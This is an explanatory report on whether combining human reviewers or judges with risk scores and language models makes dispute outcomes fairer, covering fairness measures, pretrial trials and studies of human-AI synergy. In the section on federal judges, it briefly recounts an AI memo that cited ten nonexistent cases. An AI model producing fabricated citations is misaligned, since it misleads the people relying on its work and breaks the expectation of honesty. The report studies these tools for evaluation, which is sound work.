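# Combining human judgement and algorithms in dispute resolution, and whether it makes outcomes fairer

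## The claim, the kinds of dispute and the ways of combining

When two parties cannot settle a dispute, they usually take it to a third person, such as a judge, an arbitrator, a mediator or a clerk at a payment company. Since the 1990s, software has assisted that person, at first mostly by carrying messages and offers between the parties. Now it also estimates which side is likely to be right, summarises evidence and drafts decisions. A combined decision is one in which both an algorithm's output and a person's judgement can affect the result. Courts, arbitration bodies and online platforms make some decisions this way, and the usual argument is that combining the two produces more robust and fairer decisions than using either alone.

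The argument for combining the two is that an algorithm can find patterns across many thousands of cases and apply them consistently, while a person can see what is particular to one case. For example, a buyer disputes a 60-dollar card payment to an online shop, saying that the shoes they ordered never came. The shop sends in the carrier's tracking record, which reads "delivered". An algorithm built on earlier disputes gives the buyer a 30 per cent chance of being in the right, because in most disputes with such a record the parcel had arrived. But the carrier's photograph shows the parcel outside number 14, and the buyer lives at number 41. A human reviewer who opens the photograph can see the mistake, but the algorithm does not take it into account because it uses a fixed list of recorded facts that does not include house numbers in photographs.

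Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judges' decisions, express this difference in symbols. The algorithm's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded facts. The person's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is facts about the case that the algorithm cannot observe, such as a defendant's remorse, and ε is noise, meaning anything that sways the person without being informative, such as tiredness or the party's manner. The person therefore has more information than the algorithm but can also be misled by noise. A good combination would keep U and remove ε, but this isn't guaranteed, since a judge may always distrust the algorithm or always follow it.

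Even if combining human judgement with an algorithm makes decisions more accurate, whether it makes them fairer depends a good deal on how fairness is measured. Consistency seems fair because two buyers with the same record get the same answer, whichever reviewer they draw. Attention to the particular case also seems fair, because a buyer does not lose merely for resembling other people who were wrong. These two aims can conflict. Each time a reviewer departs from the algorithm for a reason it cannot take into account, treatment becomes a little less uniform, and to an outsider a good reason can look much like a prejudice.

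The American Arbitration Association makes the boldest version of the claim. Its *Faster. Better. Smarter* (November 2025) describes a "hybrid model" that combines the analytical strength of AI with the judgement of experienced arbitrators. The association's president, Bridget Mary McCormack, promises decisions that are "faster, fairer, and more transparent". The association offers such a service itself, and it cites test results there on time and cost but gives no measurement of fairness. Court reformers tend to be more guarded. Daniel Linna, a Northwestern University law professor who studies judges' use of AI, acknowledged the risks but saw "benefits if we get this right" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work*, 2026).

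Scholars of online dispute resolution more readily say that humans and algorithms have different strengths than that combining them makes outcomes fairer. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy find that people generally prefer AI for qualities such as accuracy and value humans for discretion and empathy. They do not claim that combining the two is fairer, and they doubt that this division of strengths will last. They cite an experiment by Jinzhe Tan and colleagues in which evaluators, who were not expert mediators, judged a language model's messages to disputing parties at least as good as human mediators' messages in 84 per cent of cases. If algorithms come to do well at the tasks thought to need humans, the case for combining the two will need a different basis.

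### Courts, arbitrators, mediators and platforms

In court, a judge with the authority of the state applies the law to the parties' evidence and decides the case. A case can go ahead without both parties' consent, and the loser can often appeal. Arbitration is private, and the parties agree to it, often in a contract signed long before the dispute. They or an institution choose the arbitrator, whose award is binding and can be challenged only on narrow grounds. A mediator helps the parties find a settlement that both will accept, but cannot impose one. The effect of an algorithm's mistake therefore depends on the setting, because a party can refuse a bad suggestion in mediation but may be unable to overturn a bad award in arbitration.

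Online dispute resolution moves any of these onto a digital platform. It developed in the mid-1990s alongside internet shopping, where the parties lived far apart and the sums were too small for a lawsuit. The auction site eBay was a pioneer, and its system handled about 60 million disputes a year at its peak, according to IT-Online. Some platforms run automated negotiation, in which each side confidentially enters the figure it would accept and an algorithm checks whether the figures overlap. Others give the parties a human mediator or arbitrator who works by video or written messages. Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, two early scholars of the field, called the technology a "fourth party" beside the two disputants and the neutral third party. Courts have since adopted online processes for small claims, traffic cases, family matters and evictions.

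*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) gives three examples of what that fourth party can do. SAMA in India analyses case data, predicts outcomes and suggests resolutions. +Acordo in Brazil proposes settlements based on the details of a claim. Rechtwijzer in the Netherlands used the parties' positions and priorities to look for points of agreement.

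### Risk scores and language models

Two sorts of algorithm matter most here. The first computes a risk score, a number that estimates from recorded facts how likely some event is, such as a defendant missing a court date. The technique is often simpler than the word "AI" suggests. The Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use before trial, draws on nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its makers seem to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. They also cite a review of six pretrial instruments by Desmarais and colleagues, which found predictive accuracy between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly, if one defendant will miss court and another will not, the score gives the first a higher risk about two times in three. The buyer's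 30 per cent is the same sort of number, but it concerns something that has already happened.

A language model, an AI system trained on text, can read a case file and write a summary, advice or a complete draft decision. It can also take in material that no one has reduced to a list of factors. This makes it useful in far more disputes, but also harder to check. One can compare a risk score with what the defendant later did, but there is no comparable record of whether an opinion was legally correct or what amount of damages was right.

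### Six ways of combining

A payment company could combine its reviewer and its algorithm in at least six ways to decide the 60-dollar dispute. The simplest is to show the reviewer the algorithm's advice first. The reviewer opens the file and sees the 30 per cent and a recommendation to refuse the refund beside the documents. In the experiments that *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews, people who got the advice first decided faster and felt more confident. But a reviewer who already has an answer has less reason to open the photograph.

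Alternatively, the reviewer reads everything, records a first decision ("refund, wrong house"), and only then sees the AI's figure of 30 per cent. This order reduces over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation that one would have rejected on careful reading. However, experts who decide first tend to make less use of the advice even where the AI is more accurate than they are. If there had been no photograph, and the reviewer had just found the buyer's letter sympathetic, the 30 per cent would have been worth considering.

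With a language model, the company can have the AI write the decision. Suppose the model receives only the written submissions and drafts two paragraphs refusing the refund because the carrier confirmed delivery. The reviewer may sign the draft, change it or start again. They get a reasoned conclusion instead of a number, and must write a new one if they disagree. AAA uses a version of this process for construction disputes that rest on documents alone.

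The work can also be split into sub-tasks. The software checks the tracking number with the carrier and puts the dates in order, while the reviewer looks at the photograph, decides whose account to believe and rules on the refund. The software doesn't recommend an outcome, so the reviewer has no recommendation to rely on, although an error in the timeline could still change the result.

Routing sends some cases to the algorithm and others to a person, instead of dividing the work within each case. The company might let the algorithm settle every dispute in which it puts the buyer's chance below 5 or above 95 per cent, and send the rest to a person. This buyer's chance was put at 30 per cent, so a person reviews the case. Had it been 3 per cent, the algorithm would have refused the claim without anyone looking at the photograph. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner,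 Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes this kind of delegation, where either the person or the algorithm produces the final judgement, from arrangements that merge two judgements about the same case.

Averaging is the clearest example of merging. Without seeing the algorithm's figure, the reviewer puts the buyer's chance at 80 per cent. The average of this and the algorithm's 30 is 55, which is over half, so the buyer gets the refund. But a more cautious reviewer might have written 60. The average would then have been 45, and the buyer would have lost despite the photograph, because a fixed average doesn't depend on why the reviewer and the algorithm disagree.

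*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterpart for yes-or-no decisions that does respond to disagreement. A person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. In the 60-dollar case, the reviewer's answer is refund and the algorithm's is refuse, so a second reviewer decides. On six existing datasets, one on criminal rearrest, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions.

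### Augmentation and synergy

"Better together" can mean two things, and the difference matters a great deal for the claim. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, speak of augmentation when the combination does better than the person alone, and of synergy when it does better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone. Campagner and colleagues, who use "complementarity" as another word for synergy, give the conditions in terms of probability. Let H, A and F be the decisions of the human, the algorithm and the combination, and let X now be the true answer:

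- Augmentation: Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X).
- Synergy: Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

Suppose that out of 1,000 card disputes, the reviewers alone decide 800 correctly, the algorithm alone 850, and the two together 830. This is augmentation without synergy. The company can truthfully advertise that AI has improved its reviewers' decisions, but the algorithm alone would have decided 20 more disputes correctly. Where the law requires a human decision, augmentation may still be the relevant comparison. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "impairment" for the opposite result, in which the advice makes the person's decisions worse.

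The best-known evidence against the claim is a study of synergy by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in units of their standard deviation. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does when deciding on a refund, the shortfall was 0.27.

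The experiments mostly tested one design, so they don't rule out better results from others. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate sub-tasks fixed in advance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, adds that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI, such as through feedback on whether their answers were right. The AI systems tested are also now old. Still, *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, May 2026) found that studies showing true synergy remain rare.

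Legal scholars Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. On that view, a combined decision could win the parties' trust without being any better.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from pretrial release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial, and on what conditions. This is not a dispute between two private parties, but researchers have studied it far more closely than arbitration or refunds, for practical reasons. Many courts already use risk scores at this stage. Courts also record whether released defendants returned to court or were arrested again, so researchers can check predictions against outcomes. Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which lets researchers compare lenient and strict judges on similar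 defendants. The first randomised field trial of a risk score with real judges also studied these decisions, and covered 1,891 cases.

Even so, these measurements are flawed. No one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime, because many offences go unreported and arrests depend on how much policing an area has. A judge may also weigh things other than the predicted event, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may have been made for other reasons.

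The pretrial decision differs from the 60-dollar case in more than its stakes. The pretrial judge forecasts what someone will do, while the reviewer has to establish what already happened to a parcel. A mistake in the refund case moves money from one party to the other, so leniency towards the buyer comes at the shop's expense. The pretrial judge balances a defendant's liberty against risks to the public and to the court's schedule. The company may also never find out where the shoes went, so it would lack the kind of record that makes pretrial research possible. Findings about how people respond to advice probably apply to private disputes better than findings about error rates do, though that too needs testing case by case.

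### How many judges use AI

The best figures on US judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025 they emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3 per cent) replied. More than 60 per cent of those who replied had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily, and 38.4 per cent never had. In a later question about particular uses, 51 per cent ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had earlier reported using at least one tool.

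Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) presents the survey results under a headline that is fair if "adoption" means having tried a tool. Few judges reported using AI in the decision itself. The most common use was legal research (30.0 per cent), followed by document review (15.5 per cent). Only 4.5 per cent, about five judges, said they used AI to inform decisions, and 1.8 per cent, about two judges, said they used it to make them. Judges with strong views on AI may have been either more or less likely than others to respond, and only six appeals judges responded.

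The small figures for decisions probably understate AI's influence, because a research tool that picks which precedents a judge reads can affect the ruling even if no one calls it a decision aid. The judges also reported that other people used AI for legal research in 39.8 per cent of chambers, and some judges did not know what their staff used. One recalled a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had asked an AI system for a memo on a question she had already researched. The memo cited eleven cases, ten of which did not exist.

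## Deciding what a fairer outcome is and how to measure it

Before a payment company can test whether its reviewers decide more fairly with an algorithm, it has to define "fairer". People who argue for combining human judgement with algorithms use the word in at least four senses: more decisions are correct, parties with the same facts get the same decision, mistakes affect different groups about equally, or parties are treated properly during the process. Each sense needs its own measure, and a change that improves one can make another worse.

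### A measure for each meaning

The obvious measure of correctness is the share of cases decided wrongly, but this combines two kinds of error. In a refund case, a reviewer can pay a buyer whose parcel did arrive (a false positive) or refuse one whose parcel didn't (a false negative). A useless method can also have a low error rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 per cent of arrested people reoffend, a model that predicts no reoffending at all is right more than 95 per cent of the time. A company that receives few valid claims could likewise achieve a low error rate by refusing every refund.

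It is safer to count the two errors separately and then state how much each one matters. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, do this with a weight, ℓ:

loss = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

Both shares are fractions of all cases. With ℓ = 1 the loss is the ordinary error rate, and with ℓ = 0.5 a false positive counts half as much as a false negative. Data cannot determine ℓ, because it depends on whose harm one thinks is worse.

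Researchers can measure consistency by giving the same file to several deciders who don't talk to each other and counting how many pairs disagree. If ten reviewers get the 60-dollar file and seven grant the refund, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so two reviewers drawn at random would have a 47 per cent chance of deciding this buyer's case differently. Courts can rarely run a real case twice, so researchers compare judges who are assigned cases at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between such judges. This comparison can still miss disagreement, because two judges who each grant 40 per cent of claims might disagree about which claims to grant.

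The algorithm needs the same test. A risk score returns the same number for the same inputs, but a language model may not. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites an experiment in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which party should win each hypothetical dispute. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the least stable models changed their answer in up to half of the disputes.

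Measuring group disparity requires separate error rates for each group, namely the share of its valid claims that are refused and the share of its invalid claims that are upheld. The groups might be men and women, or people of different races, as in most pretrial research. In a private dispute they might also be small and large businesses, or people with and without a lawyer.

Procedural fairness covers being heard, getting reasons and having a neutral decider. Surveys can measure how fair the process felt to the parties. An auditor can assess whether the decider heard them by checking a sample of files to see whether each side saw the other's evidence, had time to answer it and got a decision that addressed its main argument. Neutrality is harder to audit because people seldom write down their biases. A company can test for bias by giving reviewers two versions of a file that differ only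 in an irrelevant detail, such as the buyer's name, and comparing their decisions.

### Where the measures conflict

Hearing the parties can make decisions less accurate. If the reviewer calls the buyer, they may learn that the photograph shows the wrong house, but they will also hear an accent and a tone of voice that have nothing to do with the parcel. Whether the call improves decisions depends on whether the useful facts or the irrelevant impressions have more effect. The company may want to call even if accuracy falls, because it believes people deserve a hearing.

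Treating cases with the same facts alike can conflict with spreading errors evenly across groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research by Skeem and colleagues finding that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so risk scores that ignore gender overstate women's risk. Adding gender would correct the error, but then a man and a woman with identical records would get different scores.

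Measures of group disparity can also conflict with each other for arithmetical reasons, as researchers showed during a controversy over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US criminal courts. Suppose an algorithm recommends whether to uphold claims against small shops and large shops. Half of the claims against small shops are valid, perhaps because those shops use cheaper carriers, but only a fifth of the claims against large shops are. For both groups, 80 per cent of the claims the algorithm upholds are valid (a precision of 0.8), and it upholds 80 per cent of the valid claims (a detection rate of 0.8).

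| | Against small shops | Against large shops |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims | 500 | 200 |
| Valid claims upheld | 400 | 160 |
| All claims upheld | 500 | 200 |
| Invalid claims upheld | 100 | 40 |
| All invalid claims | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A small shop that did deliver the goods is four times as likely to lose as a large shop that did. Nobody programmed this in. If v is the share of claims that are valid, then

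false positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × v / (1 − v)

With both measures at 0.8, this comes to 0.2 × v / (1 − v). The two groups' false positive rates must therefore differ whenever v differs, unless the algorithm makes no false positives. The company could lower the 20 per cent by demanding stronger evidence before upholding a claim against a small shop, but it would then refuse more buyers whose parcels really had gone missing.

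A claim that an algorithm "shows no bias" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found pretrial risk scores about equally valid across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies reported lower validity for defendants of colour. That conclusion rests on predictive parity (equal precision in the table). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that comparing false positive and detection rates might have led to a different conclusion.

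### The problem of the right answer

Researchers can measure consistency without knowing who should have won, but to measure error rates they need a right answer to compare each decision with. Pretrial release comes closest to having one. In that setting, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust missed court dates more than rearrests, because rearrests depend more on policing.

Even so, someone has to decide how a missed court date should count when judging the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues count strict treatment as correct if the defendant would have failed to appear, or committed a crime, after an unconditional release. They acknowledge that this is a limitation. Some people would miss court whatever the judge did, and demanding bail from them counts as correct although it prevents nothing. An earlier analysis of the same trial data, by Imai and colleagues, separated these people from those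 whose misconduct a stricter decision would prevent, but this required stronger assumptions.

An arbitrator's award usually has no such check, so evaluators have to use a substitute.

Evaluators can ask experts to decide a sample of the files without seeing the original result. This works for any kind of dispute and covers decisions that nobody challenged. But it is expensive, and experts disagree with each other, so at least two should decide each file, and evaluators should publish how often they differed. The experts' level of experience also matters. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, complain that many studies of legal AI compare it with research assistants or students, which leaves unclear how experienced professionals would have done.

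Evaluators can use appeal results at no cost, and the people who decide appeals have authority and time. But the reversal rate is a poor estimate of the error rate. Only losing parties appeal, and mostly those who can afford to, so a low reversal rate may just mean that the losers gave up. In arbitration, the grounds for challenge are so narrow that a badly wrong award can stand. A sudden rise in successful appeals is still a useful warning.

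Agreement with peers also takes little effort to measure. The evaluator treats whatever most other reviewers would have decided as correct. If nine reviewers refuse a refund without opening the carrier's photograph, and a tenth opens it, sees the wrong house number and grants the refund, the tenth's decision counts as wrong. The same problem affects the algorithm. Posner and Saran observe in *Judge AI* that researchers usually evaluate language models by how well they reproduce human decisions. On that measure, a combined decision can never score better than the human decisions it is compared with, because every departure from them counts as a mistake. Peer agreement is better used as a measure of consistency.

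Of these, expert labels on a random sample seem the best choice for most private disputes. Researchers can also write the case themselves so that the law points to a known answer.

### A language model that followed the law more closely than judges did

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, used cases of this kind to compare language models with judges. They borrowed an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. The defendant was a military leader who had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his support specifically at the crimes.

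Spamann and Klöhn varied two things in the file. One was the precedent, an earlier appeal decision that either required this proof, which favoured overturning the conviction, or did not require it. The other was the defendant, who was either remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers considered the precedent legally relevant and the defendant's later attitude irrelevant.

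Posner and Saran gave the four versions of the case file to GPT-4o, 25 times each, with summaries in place of the longest documents. The model's decisions followed the precedent to a significant degree, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges' decisions varied significantly with the defendant's character but not with the precedent. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40 per cent of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so an auditor who read only those reasons would have found nothing wrong. A test of neutrality therefore has to vary the case file.

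Legal formalists, who think judges should apply the law as it stands, would say GPT-4o is the better judge because it follows precedent more closely. Legal realists reply that judges also consider whether the result is just or sensible, and that a judge who departs from a rule to avoid a bad outcome may be doing the job well. Posner and Saran conclude that there is no objective standard for determining who decided better.

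They nevertheless lean towards the judges, because 91 law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, and few people think students make better judges than professionals. This argument isn't very strong, because students could be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at ignoring a defendant's personality in a written file. Realism also doesn't explain all of the judges' behaviour. The judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured overturning it than when it favoured upholding it. With only 31 judges spread over four versions, this difference may be due to chance.

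*Silicon Formalism* used newer models and a more ordinary dispute, taken from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann with 61 federal judges. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident was owed $750,000 for pain and similar losses. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. In half the versions, the judge sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the place of the accident. In the others, the judge sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

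GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. In one South Dakota version, the judges split almost evenly over an identical file, so the result depended heavily on which judge the parties drew. But consistency alone is little evidence that a decision is right. The older GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer in every South Dakota run and in no Wyoming run, possibly because it favoured the law of the parties' home state whatever the rule said.

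Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors. The South Dakota standard requires judges to weigh several factors, including where the injury happened, so a judge who chose the law of the accident state may have been using discretion the law allowed. The judges also seemed to dislike the cap. Only 31 per cent applied it, when by Klerman and Spamann's reading 46 per cent should have. One can see this as justice for an injured passenger, but without the cap the driver would have had to pay about half of the full sum himself, and he was entitled to the law's protection too.

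Evaluating a combined process raises the same difficulty. Suppose a judge reads GPT-5's answer, agrees that it states the law correctly, and overrides it to avoid the cap. Whether the judge has improved the decision or made it worse depends on whether the override counts as justice or as an error. The evaluator has to settle this before looking at the results, or the choice of definition will decide whether the judge or the model comes out ahead.

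### Why past records mislead

Once there is an agreed measure, the evaluator needs to apply it to comparable cases decided by the person alone, the algorithm alone, and both together. Without all three results, the evaluator can't tell whether the combination is fairer only than the person alone (augmentation) or fairer than both the person and the algorithm alone (synergy).

A court may have thousands of old files that researchers could use for these comparisons, each with a risk score, a decision and an outcome. But if the judge jailed the defendant, the file can't show what he would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose two defendants have the same age and criminal record. One threatens a witness in the courtroom, so the judge jails him and releases the other, who then comes back for trial. If the files don't mention the threat, a researcher might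 assume that the jailed man would have come back too, and conclude that the judge was needlessly strict.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac had to make an assumption of this kind when they estimated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool. Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this in their study of bail decisions in New York, where cases went to judges at random. They used the behaviour of defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants whom strict judges jailed would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they had to try a range of assumptions.

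Old files also don't show what else the judge was aiming at, such as punishment or deterrence. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller in the New York data because the law there limits what judges may consider when setting bail. But in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran point out that many of those judges considered the seriousness of the crime anyway. An algorithm that predicts missed court dates better than these judges may therefore be better at something that was not their only aim.

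A payment company's records have a similar gap. If the company wrongly refuses a buyer, the buyer may complain, and the company may then discover its mistake. But a buyer it wrongly pays has no reason to get in touch, so the records will make a generous process look more accurate than it is.

### What a randomised trial can recover

Researchers can use a randomized trial to solve part of the problem without guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed the method for their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomized whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in each case. The judge there chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return, but the method is easier to explain as a choice between detention and release.

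Every defendant belongs to one of four groups. Write the size of each as a share of all defendants:

- a: released, and returns to court;
- b: released, and fails to return;
- c: detained, but would have returned;
- d: detained, and would have failed to return.

The errors are b and c. The court's records show b, but they don't separate c from d. They do show the total share detained, D = c + d. Now let F be the share of defendants who would fail if the judge released everyone, so that F = b + d. This gives d = F − b, and therefore c = D − d = D − F + b. The total error rate is

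b + c = D − F + 2b

The error rate is the share of people detained, minus the share who would fail if released (F), plus twice the share who are released and do fail. F is unknown. But because chance decides which cases come with a score, F is the same in both arms of the trial, apart from random variation, so it cancels when we subtract one arm's error rate from the other's.

Suppose F per cent of defendants would fail to return if released, and count as an error either detaining someone who would have returned or releasing someone who fails to return. Without the score, the judge detains 30 per cent of defendants, and 14 per cent of all defendants are released and fail to return. The error rate is 30 − F + (2 × 14), or 58 − F per cent. With the score, the judge detains 27 per cent, and 15 per cent are released and fail to return, so the error rate is 27 − F + (2 × 15), or 57 − F per cent.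 The score reduces the error rate by one percentage point whatever F is, but because F is unknown, we can't tell from the trial whether the rate fell from 38 per cent to 37 or from 28 to 27.

That one-point change combines a one-point rise in failures to return with a two-point fall in needless detentions. If a needless detention is weighted ℓ times as heavily as a missed court date, the loss changes by 1 − 2ℓ points, so the score helps only if a needless detention is more than half as bad as a missed court date. Someone who thinks it is a third as bad should conclude from the same data that the score did harm.

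The calculation also works within each group of defendants. It can show, for example, that the score reduced the total number of errors among women and increased it among men, but not whether the two groups have equal false positive rates. Comparing those rates requires knowing how many people in each group would have returned to court if released, and F cancels out of the calculation, so its value remains unknown.

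The method assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change how they behave. It also assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the judge saw the score.

Comparison with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm did not make the decisions in either arm. Suppose that, among 100 defendants in the arm without the score, the judge released 70, including 20 whom the algorithm would have detained. The outcomes for those 20 are known. If 5 failed to return and 15 came back, the judge was wrong about 5 and the algorithm would have been wrong about 15, which is 10 more errors. But the judge also detained 10 people whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows whether they would have come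 back. If all of them would have, the algorithm would have made as many errors as the judge. If none would have, it would have made 20 more. We can conclude only that the algorithm would have made between 0 and 20 more errors than the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that limits of this kind are the tightest possible without further assumptions. The limits are narrower when the judge and the algorithm disagree less. Data from the other arm of the trial, in which judges see the score, can also narrow them, because those judges may release some people they would otherwise have detained, which shows how such people behave. The method can also evaluate an algorithm that wasn't part of the trial, because its recommendations can be worked out afterwards from the files. The researchers tested a language model this way, in addition to testing the risk score.

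In a private dispute, the cancelling trick helps only if at least one possible decision reveals who was right. If a platform never learns this, whichever way it rules, it has no value of b for the formula. It can still assign cases at random and have experts label a sample from each arm. Because the labels cover every sampled case, whatever the decision, the platform can include the algorithm alone in a direct comparison without needing limits. The accuracy of that comparison depends on how accurately the experts label the cases.

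### When deciders get used to the algorithm

In the Dane County trial analysed by Ben-Michael and colleagues, a single judge saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Using one judge guards against differences between judges, but the design assumes that the judge treats each case independently of the others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, think this unlikely. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who has the score only half of the time may ignore it throughout, or may start guessing the score when it isn't shown.

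Raji and Liu model the chance that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected. In one version, this chance grows with the share of past cases that came with a score. Suppose it is 20 per cent when no cases have scores and 60 per cent when all of them do, and that always following the score would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points. In a trial with scores in half of the cases, the chance settles at 40 per cent, so the measured effect is a 4-point rise in detention. If the court then adopts the score for every case, the chance rises to 60 per cent and the effect to 6 points, so the trial's estimate was a third too low.

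The bias can also go the other way. In another version, the judge can act on only a limited number of "high risk" warnings and pays less attention as they accumulate, so a trial that provides scores in half the cases overestimates the effect of providing them in all. In Raji and Liu's simulations on the Dane County data, changing how they spread the scores among imaginary judges altered the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. They assumed how the judges would react, so the results show how large the problem could be but don't establish that the real judge behaved this way. Imai and colleagues had tested for carry-over between cases in the real trial and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test only reshuffled the order of the cases. The share with a score stayed at half, so the test could not detect a reaction to that share.

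Their remedy is to randomise by judge as well as by case, so that some judges see the score much more often than others. In the simplest version, some judges always see it and others never do.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they keep using the algorithm. They divide the algorithm's effect into parts. Suppose a company checks each reviewer's hundredth case. Reviewers who have never had the algorithm get 80 per cent of these cases right. Those who see it for the first time on that case get 86 per cent right, so the immediate effect is +6 points. Those who have had it all along get 83 per cent right, so the habituation effect is −3 points. The global effect is the sum of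 the two, +3 points. Reviewers who had the algorithm for 99 cases and then lost it get 77 per cent right, so the skilling effect, which compares them with those who never had it, is −3 points. A negative skilling effect suggests that people have lost some of their own ability.

A company with these numbers would act differently than one with only the "+3". The algorithm helps at first, but the benefit shrinks with use, perhaps because reviewers have stopped checking its output or have stopped reading it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Retraining might restore some of the lost benefit. The company should also be cautious about relying on its reviewers to take over if the software fails.

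To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some deciders always have the algorithm, some never do, and the rest either gain or lose it at staggered dates. At any point, researchers can compare deciders who have just started or stopped using the algorithm with those who always or never have it.

The staggered design needs many deciders. In one set of simulations, deciders became more inclined to follow the algorithm the more they used it. The staggered design estimated the global effect better than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 deciders when this tendency was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. A large payment platform might have that many, but hardly any court or arbitration body would. When there are few deciders, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial in which each person either always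 or never has the algorithm. This trial estimates the global effect more efficiently, but it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation or detect a loss of skill. If the deciders share an office and talk about the software, whole offices may have to be randomised instead, which requires even more people.

Both papers mainly deal with an algorithm that stays the same and recommends one of a few fixed decisions. A language model that drafts awards may adapt to its user's habits while the user adapts to it. Wang and Baiocchi leave the design of trials for that case to future work.

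## Working out whether a combined decision can beat both its parts

A trial that compares reviewers, an algorithm and the two together takes time and needs many cases with a known right answer. Before running one, a payment company can use a few error rates to check whether the combination could beat both the reviewers and the algorithm alone, because the calculation sometimes rules this out.

### Independent errors

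One argument for combining deciders goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. If every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right more often than any single juror. Errors are independent when one juror's mistake in a case doesn't make another juror more likely to get that case wrong. If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2 per cent of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4 per cent (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right in 89.6 per cent.

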